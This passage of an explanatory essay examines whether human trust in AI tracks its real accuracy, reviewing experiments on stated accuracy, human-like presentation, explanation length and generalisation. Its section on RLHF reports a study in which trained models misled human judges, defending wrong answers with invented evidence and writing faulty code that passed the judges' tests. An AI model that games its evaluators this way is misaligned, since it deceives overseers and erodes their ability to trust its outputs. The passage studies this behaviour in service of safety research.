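People's statements about their trust also may not match what they do. Ferrario prefers to measure reliance, because researchers disagree about what trust is and measure it in many ways, sometimes with a single question. But reliance also depends on how good people are at the task themselves. Suppose two doctors both believe that a program is right 80% of the time. Unaided, one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%. If their errors are unrelated to the program's, the first doctor should usually follow the program when it disagrees with her and the second should not, although they trust it equally.

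Ferrario suggests comparing a standard medical system with one that also explains its answers, to see whether doctors rely on the second more appropriately and feel less need to check it. Ferrario counts explainability as part of trustworthiness. But if the contract is about accuracy, and the explanations neither improve the answers nor help doctors spot the wrong ones, then an explanation that increases reliance has the same effect as Tom's screen.

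Trust like Leila's can rise and fall exactly with capability and still be too high, so the experimenter also has to compare trust with accuracy at each measurement.

To expose trust like Jonas's, which rests on the prose, the experimenter has to change the prose while leaving the model's legal ability alone.

### Varying capability and appearance separately

A two-by-two design combines two levels of capability with two kinds of appearance. In a hypothetical example, an advice centre recruits 400 volunteers and randomly assigns 100 to each of four versions of a model that answers questions about housing law. Two versions are right 90% of the time and two are right 60%. At each level of accuracy, a style program has made one version's prose smoother and the other's rougher. Each volunteer asks 30 practice questions, compares the model's answers with a lawyer's, and then estimates how often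 the model will be right on new questions.

| | Smooth prose | Rough prose | Effect of prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 88% | 74% | 14 points |
| Right 60% of the time | 78% | 60% | 18 points |
| Effect of accuracy | 10 points | 14 points | |

A 30-point difference in accuracy changes the average estimate by 12 points, so the dependence *s* is 0.4. The prose changes the estimate by an average of 16 points, although the prose is unrelated to whether an answer is right. Accuracy also makes less difference to the estimate when the prose is smooth.

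If the centre had run the three-step protocol on two products as a developer might sell them, replacing an accurate model that writes smoothly with an inaccurate one that writes roughly, the average estimate would have fallen from 88% to 60%. The prose would have caused 16 points of that 28-point fall, but the volunteers' trust would have looked almost entirely warranted because accuracy fell by 30 points. Calibration would also have looked good, because those two estimates happen to be close to the truth. The other two estimates are 16 points too low for the accurate model that writes roughly and 18 points too high for the inaccurate model that writes smoothly.

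The design gives averages, which can hide differences between people. An *s* of 0.4 could mean that every volunteer responds weakly to accuracy, or that 40 in 100 follow it exactly and the rest ignore it. Showing each volunteer all four versions would distinguish these cases, but it would draw their attention to differences they might otherwise miss. The design would also fail to detect cases like Hana's, in which accuracy caused the trust but the maker's name would have sustained it anyway.

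### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) used a similar design before the protocol existed, in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They asked people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, participants saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people made 40 predictions each. The researchers told some of them nothing about the model's accuracy, and told the others that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. Each figure was the real accuracy of a model the researchers had built, but all the models made the same predictions on these 40 cases. Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

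The researchers measured how often participants who had disagreed with the model switched to its answer. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% afterwards. For self-reported trust, on a scale from one to ten, it explained 4.9% before and 0.8% afterwards. Self-reported trust and reliance therefore responded in much the same way in this experiment. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, though we can learn little about a doctor's decisions from such small stakes.

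This experiment tests the causal link from a test record to trust, but it can't test the link from capability to the record, because the researchers chose which record each person saw. If the contract is to predict these 40 cases correctly, the AI's capability stayed the same while people's trust in it changed.

The third experiment, with 1,042 people, is closer to the manipulation test. The researchers stated an accuracy of 50% or 90% and combined it with an actual score of 55%, 80% or 100% on the first 20 cases. All versions then made identical predictions on the last 20. The score people had seen affected how often they switched, whichever accuracy the researchers had stated, though the stated accuracy also had an effect. If the score had made no difference, chance would have produced such a large effect of the score in fewer than one in 100 million experiments.

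In this experiment, a change in the model's performance changed how much participants relied on it. But nobody told them which of the model's predictions were right, so they learned how well it had done mainly from the feedback screen. A made-up score might have influenced them just as much. Testing this would require varying the displayed score separately from the real one.

The feedback screen also showed participants their own scores. In the first two experiments, Yin and colleagues found signs that people relied on the model more if it had scored higher than they had, unless its score was far below its stated accuracy. Some of the change in reliance may therefore reflect what people learned about their own ability.

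### Human-like presentation

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave people more direct evidence of performance and varied the AI's appearance. Each of the 117 participants decided 60 times whether to give a maths problem to an AI or a human, and learned after each decision whether the one they chose had solved it. The problems were of two kinds, marked by colour. The AI solved 66% of each kind, while humans solved 78% of the first and 23% of the second. The best strategy was therefore to use humans for the first kind and the AI for the second.

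For 59 of the participants, the AI had a name, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions described it as an agent that did things. The other 58 saw a neutral "black box". At the end, everyone chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. In the first group, 34% assigned both kinds to the AI and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% in the second group.

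The mistake had a fairly small effect on scores. Using the AI for all 20 problems would produce 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best plan. Still, the result matters for the causal definition because it shows that presentation can affect reliance even after people have seen dozens of outcomes. The experiment cannot show how much the AI's real accuracy mattered, because accuracy was the same for both groups, so it fills in only one row of the two-by-two table. It also changed several human-like features together, so it doesn't show which of them made the difference.

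Human-like features may affect only some people. *Anthropomorphic AI chatbots reinforce the credibility of a sexist stereotype* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 2,065 American adults. A chatbot's response contained a stereotype that the evidence does not support. Conservative women rated it more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features, but liberal women did not. The features had no bearing on whether the stereotype was true, so the extra belief was unwarranted. The result concerns belief in a single claim, and people might believe a claim more readily without coming to trust the chatbot in general.

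A survey can link reliance on AI to seeing it as human-like without showing which causes which. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who credited language models with more developed cognitive capacities also agreed more often with a model's answers, with about 18% higher odds of agreeing for each extra point in their ratings. These beliefs may have increased their reliance, or both may have come from good experiences with capable models, in which case some of the reliance could be warranted.

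### Longer explanations

Language models usually give reasons with their answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how those reasons affect people's confidence in the answers. The 301 participants estimated the chance that a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions were right.

In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. They were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probabilities that the models assigned internally were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore had information about their likely mistakes that was missing from the explanations.

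The second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. The 179 participants had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in a bare statement of about nine words. The results were 25 times more likely if the first difference is real than if there is none, and for the second difference the ratio was more than 100. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, and the evidence favoured no real difference between the two.

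Length therefore raised trust without improving what Lee and See call its resolution. The participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that length was a poor guide. They also received a fixed payment and lost nothing by believing a wrong answer, so by the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, the experiment measured their judgments of accuracy rather than their trust.

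Participants had less confidence in an answer when the explanation began with an expression of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' confidence was better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. If a developer tied the wording to that probability, the wording would depend on how likely the model was to be right, and trust based on it could then be warranted. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, since they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one.

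People can also become more confident in their predictions of a model without becoming much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from practice. The study also measured confidence in predictions, which is not quite the same as trust, since someone can be very sure that a model will get a question wrong.

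### Training a model to win approval

Researchers added the extra length in those experiments, but ordinary training can also make a model more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Having people rate every answer is usually too expensive, so the developer uses an automatic substitute that imitates their ratings.

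The researchers compared small models before and after this training. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run tests on it. The judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which version of a model they were judging. For the questions about passages, the researchers tried two substitutes, one based on general preferences between chatbots and one based on people's judgments of this task.

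| Task and training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | a rise of 18.3 points |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained models defended wrong answers about the passages with selective or invented evidence, a danger Jonas's tenants also faced.

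The programming result is more worrying for careful people because these judges ran their own tests. They tended to write simple ones, and the automatic substitute rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained models produced faulty programs that passed every test the judges wrote. Like Ruth, the judges had test results, but the training had weakened the connection between passing the tests and being correct.

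The last column of the table is close to a measure of sensitivity, because it counts how often people trusted a wrong output. It covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so an increase can't come from the trained model facing harder questions. A reliabilist would look at the judges' error rate, which was 58.5% after one kind of model training, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

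The experiment bears on the causal definition because approval rose with almost no rise in capability. It does not show how approval would have responded if capability had changed. It also does not show which feature of the new answers raised approval, because the training changed many features together. The judges assessed single outputs under time pressure, and they might have learned to trust such a model less over months of use. The models had about seven billion parameters and were far less capable than those of 2026. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but Wen and colleagues worry that the remaining ones may be harder to catch.

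### From answers people saw to questions they did not

People who use a general-purpose model can't try every question in advance, so they generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people do this. A participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, on subjects ranging from law to arithmetic.

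For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. A statistical model of their responses predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

An example in the paper shows how users' generalisations can make a more capable model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may conclude that it can do all of mathematics. If the user then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets only two-thirds of them right, whereas the first model gets everything right if the user gives it only arithmetic.

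The user trusts the second model to do single-variable calculus because it is good at multivariable calculus. Removing its multivariable skill would reduce that trust, but giving it the missing single-variable skill would have no effect unless the user tried it on a single-variable problem. The user's trust is therefore warranted for a contract that requires multivariable calculus but unwarranted for one that requires single-variable calculus. An experiment that measured only trust in the model's mathematics could not distinguish the two.

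Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models on how well people could anticipate their successes and failures. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, let *b* be the user's confidence in the answer, and let α be the weight given to wrong answers. The score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

and the researchers averaged and rescaled these scores to lie between 0 and 1. A user who relies on a model only when at least 50% confident corresponds to α = 1, and one who requires 99% confidence corresponds to α = 99. GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). The paper concludes that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly, because people become overconfident in them.

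The second result is weaker than it sounds because, at the 99% threshold, all eight models scored within 0.013 of each other, and the highest score was 0.392. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so it is roughly the average doubt, 1 − *b*, that users have about them. On average, users would be a little over 60% confident in a wrong answer from either GPT-4 or the much weaker model that scored highest. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's greater ability did not help people recognise its mistakes.

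This matters for safety as well as for the causal definition, because a user who relies on such generalisations could easily trust a model on a question it gets wrong. However, the confidence figures come from a statistical model of survey responses about unnamed, hypothetical language models. The participants had not spent weeks using GPT-4 and learning its particular weaknesses.

Some evidence suggests that experience would help less than one might hope. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence against it. Dreyfuss and Raux think people assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. In their experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance on school maths problems. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and did about as well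 on problems people found hard as on those they found easy. Yet for each additional percentage point of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their prediction for ChatGPT by about 0.32 percentage points. After seeing ChatGPT fail a problem, they lowered their predictions more if the problem was easy for humans.

People make a similar assumption about choices that have no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user, and their average predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. The study measures how well people predict a model's choices, which they could do badly whether or not they trusted it.

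Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people react to real mistakes by a chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed 905 current or expecting parents conversations in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated all the answers as equally useless, but some of the misunderstandings were more natural than others. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more natural mistake than a discussion of baby food. Participants who saw the stranger mistakes lost about 75% more trust. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more natural mistakes. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use the chatbot.

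Both groups judged the same chatbot, and most of its answers to other questions were very useful. It had failed in every conversation they saw, so some loss of trust was warranted in both groups. Those who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust because the mistakes were so unlike a human's, but that was a poor guide to how often the chatbot made them.
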